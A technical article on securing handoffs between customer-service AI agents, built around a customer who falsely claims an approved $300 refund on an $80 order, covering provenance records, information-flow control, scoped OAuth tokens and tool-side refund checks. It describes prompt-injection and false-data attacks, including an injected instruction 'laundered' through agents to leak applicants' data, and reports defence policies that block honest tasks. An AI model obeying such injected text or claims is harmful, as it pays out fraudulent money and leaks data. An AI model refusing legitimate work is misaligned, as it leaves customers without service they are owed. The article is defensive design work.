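| Filtered transcript | Whatever the filter keeps | Details in the removed messages | A filter, and tests to keep it working |
| Model-written summary | The summary's wording, through the triage agent's model | Details the model leaves out | A prompt and perhaps an extra model call |
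| Structured handoff record | The fields that hold her claims | Anything that has no field | Fields, and code to fill them from the shop's systems |
| Case number only | Which case the agent opens, if she can supply the number | She has to explain everything again | Little, if the shop already has a case system |

The full transcript keeps details that nobody thought to ask about, such as a remark that the parcel went to a neighbour. A filter could drop the customer's messages and keep the results of tool calls, so the refund agent would see the $80 price but not the customer's $300 claim. But it would also miss her account of what was wrong with the order, and the claim would still reach the refund agent if the triage agent had politely mentioned her "approved refund".

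Developers can tell the triage agent's model to keep the words "customer says" in a summary, but they can't rely on it to do so every time. If the refund agent receives only a case number, it sees no persuasive text from the handoff and looks up the order itself. The software should take the case number from the current session, because a customer asked to type it might enter someone else's.

Under any of these options, the customer can still repeat her whole claim, because she writes to the refund agent directly after the handoff. But a good format can ensure that the agent receives the claim as something she said rather than as part of the shop's records.

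### A handoff record for the $80 order

Suppose the customer logged in with a password at the start of the chat. Her handoff record could look like this:

| Field | Value | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Password, at the start of this chat | Verified by the login system |
| Order | 1042, placed from the logged-in account | Verified by the order database |
| Price paid | $80 | Verified by the order database |
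| Delivered | 12 days before this chat | Verified by the order database |
| Approval number | Empty, no search made | Only an approvals system may fill this in |
| Earlier approval | $300 | Claimed by the customer, message 1 |
| Earlier identity check | Yes | Claimed by the customer, message 1 |
| New email address | The address she typed | Claimed by the customer, message 1 |
| Reason for contact | Refund and account change | Inferred by the triage agent's model |

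A model has to pick the claims out of the customer's message and could misread them, so each claim comes with a message number that lets someone check the original wording. The handoff records the earlier approval only as an amount and the identity check only as yes or no. A free-text field would be more flexible, but the customer could use it to pass an argument to the refund agent.

The approval number field is empty because none of the shop's agents can search for approvals. The record should distinguish this from a search that found nothing, which would count against her claim.

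Existing test data has the same gap. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations, in which the agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of them, the customer gave explicit permission before a change, but none of the 26 tools recorded an approval, so the permission existed only as chat text. The paper proposes logging twelve fields for every event, including its source, an approval number and a session number.

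### Who may write "verified"

Only trusted software should be able to write the verified fields, because a customer could talk a model into filling them in. The simplest safeguard is to leave these fields out of the form the model completes at the handoff and have ordinary code add them afterwards from the shop's systems. According to OpenAI's reference pages, the function that filters the history in the Agents SDK also receives the application's shared state. It could therefore replace the transcript with a record built from that state, as long as the state's verified fields contain only checked values.

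The list of facts to verify can be fairly short. *LEANGUARD* (2026) translates the retail policy of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, into 17 formal rules. For a return, the rules require that the customer has logged in and owns the order, that the agent has read the order's status, that the order has arrived, and that the customer has confirmed the return.

The shop could attach the customer's account number to each tool call separately from the values the model writes, so the model can't change the number. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design in which the platform attaches the agent's identity this way.

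The full transcript should stay on the shop's server. The customer's device would send only her new message and a session identifier, and the server would add the message to its own copy. Nobody outside the shop could then alter message 1 after the record had cited it. If the customer said that the triage agent had promised her $300, staff could check the transcript. The developers can pass on a compact record without deleting anything, since a filter can leave the saved history intact.

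But "claimed by the customer" is just more text in the input to the refund agent's model, and the role-label experiments suggest that a persuasive style can outweigh such labels. Ordinary code has to act on the provenance for it to limit what the agent does.

### Labels that software enforces

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and copies the label to anything made from that data. A tool can then reject a value because of its label, even if the model has accepted the value.

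*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of label for trustworthiness. The simpler kind has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and anything made from both is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U). The richer kind is the set of everyone who could have written the data. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the union of their sets.

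The second kind suits a handoff. In the shop, the price would have the label {order database} and the claim would have the label {customer}. A summary of both would have the label {order database, customer, triage model}, even if it read like a case note. The developers could make `issue_refund` accept an amount only if its label is {order database}, and the tool would then reject any figure taken from the summary.

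CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds such labels into an agent. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it uses two models and an interpreter:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call. It does this before anyone fetches outside data.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it.
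3. If the program needs something from an email or web page, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answer as another labelled value.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

A malicious email can therefore change a value, such as an address, but it can't add a new step to the program.

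Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, with the answer limited to yes or no if necessary.

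If the model itself reads the variable's contents, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and any tool that requires a trusted context will not run. A policy can be less strict about a yes-or-no answer, because it carries too little information to contain an instruction.

### What the AgentDojo tests found

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that an agent reads. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Against FIDES, 21 attacks succeeded with its policies off and none with them on.

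The policies also blocked honest work. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In the banking suite, which is closest to refunds, FIDES completed about half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Some tasks failed by design because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file. A stronger model raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

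*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for CaMeL. With CaMeL's policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Turning the policies on stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simpler defences in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026).

The shop's customer may be supplying false information, which AgentDojo's standard attacks don't test because they consist of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that use false data on AgentDojo. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a model that detects injected instructions, flagged none of the 108 false items. CaMeL with normal policies reduced the attacks' success rate from 49.1% to 23.1%. A stricter version, which also tracked how data influenced the choice of steps, stopped them all, but complete policies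 are much harder to write for a real system.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the drawbacks of these systems have been overstated, because earlier comparisons ignored that unprotected agents in real use usually need a person to approve each risky step. When they counted only tasks finished without any approval, an ordinary agent running o3-mini completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

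Their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1%. It gives the model information about the labels and policies in advance, so that the model can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving each action based on it. In the shop, the user is the customer, who would presumably endorse her own claim, so the request would have to go to a member of staff.

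Another design, *APPA* (2026), lets developers add labels gradually, so they can keep using tools that have none yet. This matters to a business with older software, because someone has to add each label, and CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns before it can write a plan.

### How a label can disappear between agents

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the handoff. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' records from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator didn't follow it, but included it in the request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

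Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any system that has at least two agents and one tool with untrusted output, if users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. In such a system, some request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure on its own.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output, so such data can travel only in the variables, where it keeps its labels and the next agent's planning model can't see it. They tested five models with 949 attack attempts for each model and setup:

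| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents was boundary laundering. On a separate set of multi-step work tasks, individual CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. The security benefit depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it might not resist attackers who adapt.

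These agents called one another as tools, so the results don't measure handoffs. A handoff that passes on the whole transcript has no separate channel for data. The shop could use the idea by giving the refund agent a fixed instruction, such as "handle this refund request", and attaching the handoff record as labelled data.

### When the user makes the claim

Multi-CaMeL would still not stop the shop's customer. It treats the user's message as trusted, so her $300 claim could legitimately appear in the instruction. Kolluri and colleagues state explicitly that PRUDENTIA, FIDES and CaMeL all treat the user as trusted and outside data as untrusted, and that attacks by the user are out of scope.

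That makes sense for an office assistant, because a user gains nothing by tricking her own assistant into misusing her mailbox. In customer service, the customer and the company running the agent don't share interests in this way. Siu and colleagues define an indirect injection partly by its unauthorised source, whereas a direct injection comes from an authorised user whose instruction conflicts with higher-priority ones. A check on who may instruct the agent would therefore not stop a direct injection by a logged-in customer.

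AgentDojo is also unlike a support chat because its tasks have one user message each, while τ-bench conversations average about seven, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. *FraudBench* (2026) is more like a support chat, with a banking agent whose caller is the attacker. The agent can succeed by refusing a request or passing it to someone else.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, do treat the user as a possible attacker. One of their ten case studies is a support chatbot for a furniture retailer. They consider the retailer's own documents fairly safe and the user's messages the main risk, and they compare three designs:

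- **Topic classifier.** A separate model rejects questions that aren't about furniture. A user can get around it by combining a relevant question with an irrelevant one.
- **Action selector.** The system compares each request with a list of permitted ones and runs the closest match. This is much safer, but it turns away honest customers whose requests nobody expected.
- **Context minimisation.** A model turns the request into a query, and the software removes the customer's words before a model writes the reply. Her words can't influence how the model presents the result.

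The topic classifier would let the customer with the $80 order through, and the relevance check in OpenAI's airline demo probably would too. An action selector could offer "refund this order" and let code supply the amount. Context minimisation resembles a handoff record without a transcript. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount.

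The furniture case applies only partly to the shop. The furniture retailer's chatbot can do only what customers could already do on the website, so they would gain nothing by falsely claiming an approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss other harms: leaked data, actions on other people's orders and embarrassing replies. The shop's agent can issue refunds, which customers can't do themselves, so a customer who lies to it could gain $220.

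The shop could adapt FIDES by labelling the customer's messages as untrusted. Costa and colleagues allow this, although they trust user messages by default. But her first message would then make the conversation untrusted, and the standard policy would block `issue_refund` even for the $80 she is owed.

A more useful rule would allow an untrusted decision to issue a refund but require a trusted amount, because a customer is entitled to ask for a refund but not to set its size. FIDES can already apply the reverse rule to messages, requiring a trusted decision to send one but allowing untrusted text inside it. The refund agent could decide to call `issue_refund` after reading the customer's message, then pass the price as a variable from the order database. The amount would keep the label {order database}, and the tool would accept $80 and refuse $300. Whether she deserves the $80 would still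 depend on the refund policy.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL that checks the whole plan before any tool runs, already has a separate label for user input. One of its example rules blocks a payment if untrusted data has affected the recipient or the amount. But Nikolaou and colleagues label any value written directly into the plan as trusted. If the planning model read the customer's message and wrote 300 into the plan, that figure could be labelled as trusted even though it came from her. To prevent this, the shop would have to require the amount to be a variable from the database and reject numbers that the model wrote itself.

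The same approach would not work for the email change. Only the customer can say what her new address is, so `change_email` would never work if it refused every address with her label. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a record of where content came from and a record of who holds authority and who passed it on. It proposes that software check both when the tool is called. In the shop, the first record would show that the address came from the person in the chat, as it should. The second would have to show that this person may change the account.

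## Whose authority does the receiving agent use, and can it shrink at each handoff?

When the refund agent calls `issue_refund`, the software behind the tool has to determine whose permissions apply. If it applies the agent's, the customer's $300 refund could go through, because the agent needs to be able to refund other people's larger orders. If it applies the customer's, she can get back $80 at most.

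### Three ways to give an agent permissions

In the simplest arrangement, all the agents log in to the shop's systems through one shared service account, which has every permission that any of them needs. The order system's log would show that "support" issued a refund, but not which agent did it or for which customer.

A shop can instead give each agent its own identity, so the refund agent can issue refunds but can't change email addresses. Staff can then see which agent acted and switch one off without stopping the others. Surapani and colleagues give the example of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents. An agent there works under a role, a named set of permissions, and Amazon checks every call against it. But the role isn't linked to the person the agent is serving. When one agent brings in another, it uses the role's permissions rather than a narrower version of what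 that person delegated. The researchers say Google's and Microsoft's platforms follow the same pattern, but they worked from official documentation and didn't audit any company's live system.

In the third arrangement, the login system derives a credential from the customer's own login. The credential shows that the agent is acting for her account, and the tool applies her permissions. ServiceNow's agents similarly ran with the permissions of whoever started them, which failed when someone else wrote the text that steered them.

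### What standing authority puts within reach

The first two arrangements give agents standing authority, meaning powers they hold all the time, whoever they are talking to. If A(x) is the set of actions that agent x may take, the actions a customer could cause through the shop's chat are:

A(triage) ∪ A(refund) ∪ A(account)

Separate identities limit the damage if someone steals one agent's credential, but they don't reduce this total, because each handoff brings in another agent with all of its powers. A customer in the chat can reach those powers without stealing a credential, since the triage agent's job is to pass her on to other agents.

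In symbols, Gallo's four conditions for a confused deputy show where this goes wrong. A privilege (o, r) is an operation o on a resource r, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that party p has. With U as the customer and D as the refund agent, the conditions are:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)
3. U sends D a request.
4. D carries out (o, r) because of that request.

If (o, r) is a $300 refund on the customer's order, then under standing authority the first two conditions are true before she types anything, and the third is true of every support chat. The only condition left is the fourth, which depends on whether the refund agent's model treats her claims as true.

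### The intersection rule

The remedy is to have the tool check more than the agent's own permissions:

permitted actions = what the agent may do ∩ what this customer is entitled to ∩ what this task was opened for

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. Suppose the refund agent may refund up to $500 on any order. The customer is entitled to a refund of up to $80 on her own order, number 1042, and the shop opened this task to deal with that order. The agent can therefore refund up to $80 on order 1042, but it cannot refund $300, whatever the transcript contains.

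| Requested action | Agent may do it | Customer is entitled to it | Task covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 on order 1042 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund $300 on order 1042 | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Refund $40 on another recent order of hers | Yes | Yes | No | Refused until the shop opens a task for it |
| Refund $80 on a stranger's order | Yes | No | No | Refused |
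| Change her email address | No | Yes | No | Refused |

The agent's own limit would matter if she had bought a $600 sofa. She might be entitled to the full $600, but the agent could refund only $500, and a person would have to handle the rest.

Siu and colleagues describe permissions as a graph in which the agent has its own links to resources, separate from each user's links. For example, user A is allowed to open calendar A but not calendar B, while the agent can reach both. If the system checked only the agent's link, user A could read calendar B through the agent.

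The rule works only if ordinary code determines the customer's entitlement from her login and the order database. The code also has to update the entitlement after each payment, or two separate refunds of $80 would both pass. The rule can allow exceptions as long as they come from a system of record. If a manager really had approved $300, for example, the approvals system would have a record of it, and code could raise the entitlement to match.

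The task is easier to manipulate because the triage agent's model may choose it after reading the customer's message. Surapani and colleagues warn that when a system derives permissions from a request in ordinary language, a manipulated request can produce a task that is too broad. But if the customer talked the triage agent into opening a task for a $300 refund, her entitlement would still cap the refund at $80. The task limit is more useful against mistakes, and against text from outsiders that might lead the agent to act on her other orders.

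### What shrinks at a handoff

Attenuation means narrowing a permission each time one party passes it to another. In Gallo's notation, Cᵢ is the authority that reaches step i of a chain, and every step has to satisfy Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so no step can add authority or restore what an earlier step dropped.

Applied carelessly, this rule would break a support chat. The shop's triage agent can only read an order's status. If the software passed on only the triage agent's own permissions, the refund agent could only read the order's status and couldn't issue a refund. A receiving agent usually needs stronger tools than the agent before it, which is why the handoff takes place.

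The shop can avoid this by keeping the two kinds of authority apart. The customer's authority, already limited to the task, travels down the chain and can only shrink. Each agent's own limits apply when that agent acts, and they don't carry over:

permitted at step i = Aᵢ ∩ Cᵢ

The triage agent can then pass on a right to an $80 refund that it can't use itself. This fits Gallo's model, because the customer is entitled to cause that refund.

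An agent can't pass on authority that the shop has already removed. Once the shop has narrowed the customer's authority to a refund on order 1042, for example, the refund agent can't hand her to the account agent with permission to change her email address. The shop has to go back to her login and open a second task. The extra step prevents a conversation about a refund from turning into a change of account details.

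### A token that carries the limits

OAuth is a widely used set of standards that lets one program act for a user in another program without her password. After the customer logs in, an authorisation server issues an access token, which the program presents with each request. Ordinary OAuth tokens describe permissions with short labels called scopes. A scope such as `refunds` has no field for an order number or an amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) adds structured details, which could include both.

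Token exchange (RFC 8693), a published standard since 2020, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step. The program sends a subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for, and can add an actor token, which identifies who will act. In the new token, the customer is the subject and the refund agent is the actor. The shop's version might look like this:

| Part of the token | Value |
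|---|---|
| Subject | The customer's account |
| Actor | The refund agent |
| Audience, the service that may accept it | The refund service |
| Permission | A refund of up to $80 on order 1042 |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |

If another agent takes over later, the new token can list the refund agent as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, this list is only for information, and a service has to base its decision on the current actor and the token's main fields. The standard also lets the authorisation server decide how broad the new token is. A token can therefore contain a complete history of its handoffs and still be no narrower than it was at the start.

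A plain token works for anyone who holds it. The server can make a stolen token useless by tying it to a cryptographic key that only the refund agent's software has. The software should also attach the token to tool calls itself, so the token never appears in the model's context, where a customer might get the model to reveal it.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

With ordinary OAuth, an agent that wants a narrower token has to ask the authorisation server for one. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder add the restriction itself. They use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code and can't practically be reversed. The issuer has a secret key K and creates the first code from the token's identifier. Each restriction then uses the previous code as its key:

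s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order 1042 only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most $80")

The refund agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and s₂. It could add a third restriction by calculating s₃, but it couldn't remove the $80 limit because that would require s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The refund service knows K, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Biscuit, a newer format, serves a similar purpose using public-key signatures, which let a service check a token without the secret used to create it.

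An agent that adds a restriction to a token still has the broader token it started with, so narrowing protects against later agents but not against the one handing over. The restriction also has no effect unless the service that checks the token can interpret it.

Kolhe wrote in March 2026, in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, that no major identity provider natively supported macaroons or Biscuit. He works on agent security for Okta, one of those providers, so he should know the market, but he also has a stake in it.

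A small shop may not need special tokens if it runs all three agents and their tools itself. It can store the customer's account, the order and the limit in a task record on its own server, where each tool can look them up. The tokens become more useful when different companies run the agents and tools and have no shared database.

### Who checks what at each hop

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built an authorisation broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and checks every delegation and call. Adapted to the shop, the checks would be:

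| Moment | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Login system | The customer's password or other proof |
| Start of the task | Authorisation server | That the order belongs to her account, what she paid and whether the return period is still open |
| Handoff | Authorisation server | That the old token is genuine and current, that the agent presenting it is the one that received it, and that the new token is no broader |
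| Tool call | Refund service | The signature, expiry and any cancellation, the agent's identity and $500 limit, the order and the amount |

No language model makes any of these decisions. The receiving agent doesn't have to judge whether the triage agent was right about the customer, because its judgment can't add permissions to the token. Dantuluri and Sundi treat keeping models out of these decisions as the requirement that all the others depend on, since a model that controls access can also grant it when it shouldn't.

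### How authority gets lost on the way

Surapani and colleagues describe a confused deputy problem in a chain of agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The first agent passes this request to a finance agent without passing on its own read-only limit. The finance agent then calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The tool correctly identifies the program that called it, but can't detect that a stranger's email caused the payment.

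The mistake happened at the transfer, when the read-only limit was dropped. In a second example, the limit stays in place. A user asks an assistant to summarise her week's meetings, and a calendar invitation contains a request for her salary details. The software blocks the assistant from looking up her salary or emailing it to an outside address because the user's task covered only reading the calendar, so it doesn't have to recognise the invitation as an attack. Surapani and colleagues worked this example out on paper, so it illustrates the logic but doesn't measure how well any product would perform.

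They also show that the result depends on where the check takes place. A check at the email service has only a valid token and an outside recipient to go on. Without information about the earlier steps, it has to block all outside email or let this message through. The shop's refund service would be in the same position if it received only the refund agent's login. It could refuse every refund above a fixed amount, but it couldn't check whether this customer was owed this refund.

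### How far current tools are from this

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes. They then consider whether the agent could still exceed the authority it was given. From this they derive eight requirements:

- A human grant that software can trace through every hop
- Permissions that can only narrow
- Credentials that work only for the agent that received them
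- A short lifetime for each credential
- Regular replacement of keys
- Cancellation that reaches every service promptly
- A complete log that resists tampering
- Decisions made outside the model

They applied these eight requirements to the default settings of three agent libraries, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and none met any of them. These libraries aren't presented as authorisation systems, so developers have to add one. They also assessed the authorisation part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It fully met the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly met several others, but had no way to narrow permissions between agents.

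Dantuluri and Sundi also cite Mellafe Zuvic's audit of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. By default, none of these checked the values in each call before running it. In the shop's case, such software would check that the refund agent may use `issue_refund`, but not whether it may refund $300 on this order.

The evidence behind the eight-part comparison is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of a model, but judged CrewAI and AutoGen by reading their code and MCP by reading its specification. They did not include OpenAI's Agents SDK. Their two tables give MCP different ratings on three of the eight requirements (key replacement, cancellation and logging), which shows how much judgement the ratings involve. The main finding about narrowing is firmer, because Surapani and colleagues separately found no way to narrow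 authority between agents in either MCP or Bedrock Agents.

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker resisted all four types of attack that they simulated. In 2,000 simulated delegations, an agent controlled by an attacker could reach all 8,100 possible actions with a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with a narrowed one. These numbers mostly reflect the size of the simulated system and of the average assigned task. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, as a working signature check should. The speed measurement is more informative, because each decision took only about 2.6 microseconds, which is too little time to justify leaving out the checks.

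The tests did not use a language model, and the broker's code is not public. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The broker accepted a stolen token when the attacker could impersonate the agent it belonged to, so the scheme relies on identifying agents correctly.

Many live systems lack even basic authentication. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, which found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

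### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules, has published standards for the general parts, such as token exchange. The work specific to AI agents is mostly drafts. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it has no official standing unless a working group adopts it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is probably the broadest of them. It describes how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Contributors to its July version include people from Amazon, OpenAI and Okta. Surapani and colleagues say that no working group had adopted it by mid-August, and that it implies checks on each tool call without specifying them.

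Other individual drafts from 2026 cover parts of the same ground:

- Liu and Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several hops.
- Kumar (2026), in *DAAP*, uses token exchange to narrow permissions, but leaves payments and budget ledgers to other specifications. A shop that wanted a running total of a customer's refunds would have to build that itself.
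- Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, relies entirely on existing mechanisms.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose logs that connect an action to the user's intent and to the permissions passed along the way.

These drafts mostly agree on the components but disagree on how to combine them, so a shop that starts with short-lived OAuth tokens and token exchange probably won't have to discard that work.

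The OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth. Its guidance on AI agents, as quoted by Kolhe, lists narrowing permissions along a chain as one of the problems that get harder as agents delegate to other agents.

NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST still asks basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November 10 conference session on NIST's next steps. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST summarizes the comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

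### Proof of continuity

A narrow token doesn't help if the agent also holds a broader credential and uses that instead. Suppose the shop lets the refund agent make goodwill payments of up to $500 on its own authority. The agent then has two credentials in the customer's chat, her $80 token and its own. If her story persuades the agent to use its own, the refund service receives a genuine credential from the right agent for an amount within the $500 limit.

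Gallo proves that no system can have all three of these properties:

- It decides without considering which request caused an action.
- Its agents can hold authority of their own alongside a customer's.
- It is safe from confused deputies.

He proposes giving up the first, since services usually need some authority of their own. Under his proposal, proof of continuity, a step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ is valid only if two things are true:

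PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) and Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

Proof of relationship (PoR) is evidence that the second step continues the first within the same request. It is combined with the usual rule that authority can't grow. A $300 refund that began with the customer's message would exceed the $80 of authority her request started with. The agent's separate $500 authority wouldn't count, because it didn't come from her request.

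The proof follows quickly from the definitions, but the evidence is hard to produce. Gallo leaves open how software should decide when an agent is starting something on its own. If an agent believed the customer, it could record the $300 refund as a goodwill payment it had decided to make itself. The refund would then start a new chain based on the agent's authority, without breaking the rule that authority can't grow.

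A follow-up, Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, compares the theory with an open-source program called PIC-X, as it stood in September. PIC-X does make sure that authority only narrows, but Gallo lists several parts of the proposal that it doesn't yet carry out:

- It doesn't observe the handoff. Any approved program that obtains the previous step's token can continue the chain, whether or not anyone handed the token over.
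- It doesn't tie the token to the request that the token is supposed to continue.
- It doesn't restrict the token to a particular receiving service.
- It has no working way to cancel a token before it expires.

Gallo plans to add trusted components that watch each handoff and sign a receipt for it. Even then, his protection against confused deputies would work only if every route to a tool passed through the check and the software could trace each action to the request that caused it. Tracing actions is hard when one conversation affects another through a database or stored memory. For example, a false approval saved to the customer's profile last week could influence a refund today. Gallo describes PIC-X as an illustration, not as proof that the approach works in practice.

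A shop could get much of the benefit by keeping the agent's own credential out of customer chats. A separate process could handle goodwill payments, leaving the refund agent with only the customer's token.

### What a narrow token can't settle

A customer who is locked out has no login from which to delegate authority. The same was true of the people Meta's recovery tool served, and it is true of anyone who ordered as a guest. These customers have no entitlement until the shop establishes who they are in another way. An agent that helps them before then is using the shop's authority, so the intersection rule gives no protection.

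A login doesn't prove who is using the account. If a thief is using the customer's unlocked phone, the server will issue a valid token with all the owner's rights, including the right to change the email address. The limits on the agent, the customer and the task would all permit the change. The shop can only prevent this by asking for new proof of identity before such an action.

An agent can also misuse a valid token within its limits. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo on a certain day, up to $1,500, and the search finds one for $847. A token with a $1,500 limit would block a charge of $1,600 but allow a $1,400 ticket on the same route. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to pass on the fact that "cheapest flight" had narrowed to a charge of exactly $847. Similarly, the customer's token would let the refund agent pay her $80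 even if she had kept the goods or had only asked for an exchange.

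## Which checks belong in the refund and account tools themselves?

The software behind `issue_refund` runs after the model decides to pay and before any money moves. A tool-side check is a fixed rule that this software enforces in ordinary code, so no model can waive it.

If the refund agent's prompt says never to refund more than the order price, the model reads that rule along with the customer's story, and the rule makes a $300 refund less likely. But IBM's airline tests showed that a strategic customer can often get an agent to break a written policy. When the rule is in the refund tool, the code compares the requested amount with the order price. If the amount is too high, the tool returns an error and the payment code never runs. The customer's wording can't change the result because the comparison doesn't use her message.

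A prompt can also fail without an attacker. Saboo and Dong (2026) call system prompts "soft constraints" in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, partly because developers can change the prompts while tuning them and a new model may respond differently to the same words.

Checks in the tools can also fail if the code has a bug, as Meta says happened with the Instagram resets, or if the model supplies the numbers being compared. If the refund agent's model fills in both the refund amount and the order price, a customer who can influence one can influence the other. The tool therefore has to look up the price itself, in line with Amit's advice on the booking system.

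### The refund tool's checks, in order

The model needs to give `issue_refund` only an order number and an amount. The tool should fetch everything else itself.

| Check | What the tool looks up | What it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer identity | The account logged in to this session | A call made without a login |
| 2. Order ownership | The account that placed the order | A refund on a stranger's order |
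| 3. Amount | The payment, less earlier refunds | $300 on an $80 order |
| 4. Return window | The delivery date and the date she first asked | A request made on day 45 |
| 5. Double execution | Refunds already made for this request | A repeat of a refund that went through |
| 6. Destination | The original payment method | A card number typed into the chat |
| 7. Caps | Recent totals for this customer and for the whole shop | A refund that would exceed either total |

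The tool should check ownership before the amount, because otherwise its error message could reveal how much another customer had paid. Guest orders have no account to compare, so the shop would need other proof of ownership, such as a link sent to the email address on the order.

For the amount, let P be what the customer paid and R the total of all refunds made or in progress. The tool accepts an amount a only if:

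0 < a ≤ P − R

P has to be the amount the customer actually paid. A customer who used a $20 voucher on an $80 order paid $60 and could get back at most $60. The lower limit keeps the payment system from receiving a negative refund, which it might treat as a charge.

This check can fail when two refund requests arrive at once. Suppose the customer has two chats open and the agent in each requests an $80 refund at the same moment. Both calls read R as zero and pass the check, so she receives $160. To prevent this, the database has to lock the order's record from the moment the tool reads R until it has recorded the new refund.

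Even with the lock, the shop could pay a partial refund twice. Say the agent refunds $40 for a missing part, the payment service sends the money, and its reply gets lost. The agent tries again, and the second $40 passes the check because 40 ≤ 80 − 40. Programmers prevent this by attaching an idempotency key to the request, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. When the payment service receives a key it has already processed, it returns the first result without paying again. The key should come from the shop's case record, since a model might write a new one on each attempt.

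The refund tool should count the return window up to the day the customer first asked for a refund. Otherwise, a customer who starts a chat on the last day of a 30-day window would lose the refund if the chat ran past midnight.

Sending refunds only to the original payment method makes a stolen account less useful to a thief, because the money goes back to the owner. Store credit lacks this protection, because anyone who controls the account can spend it.

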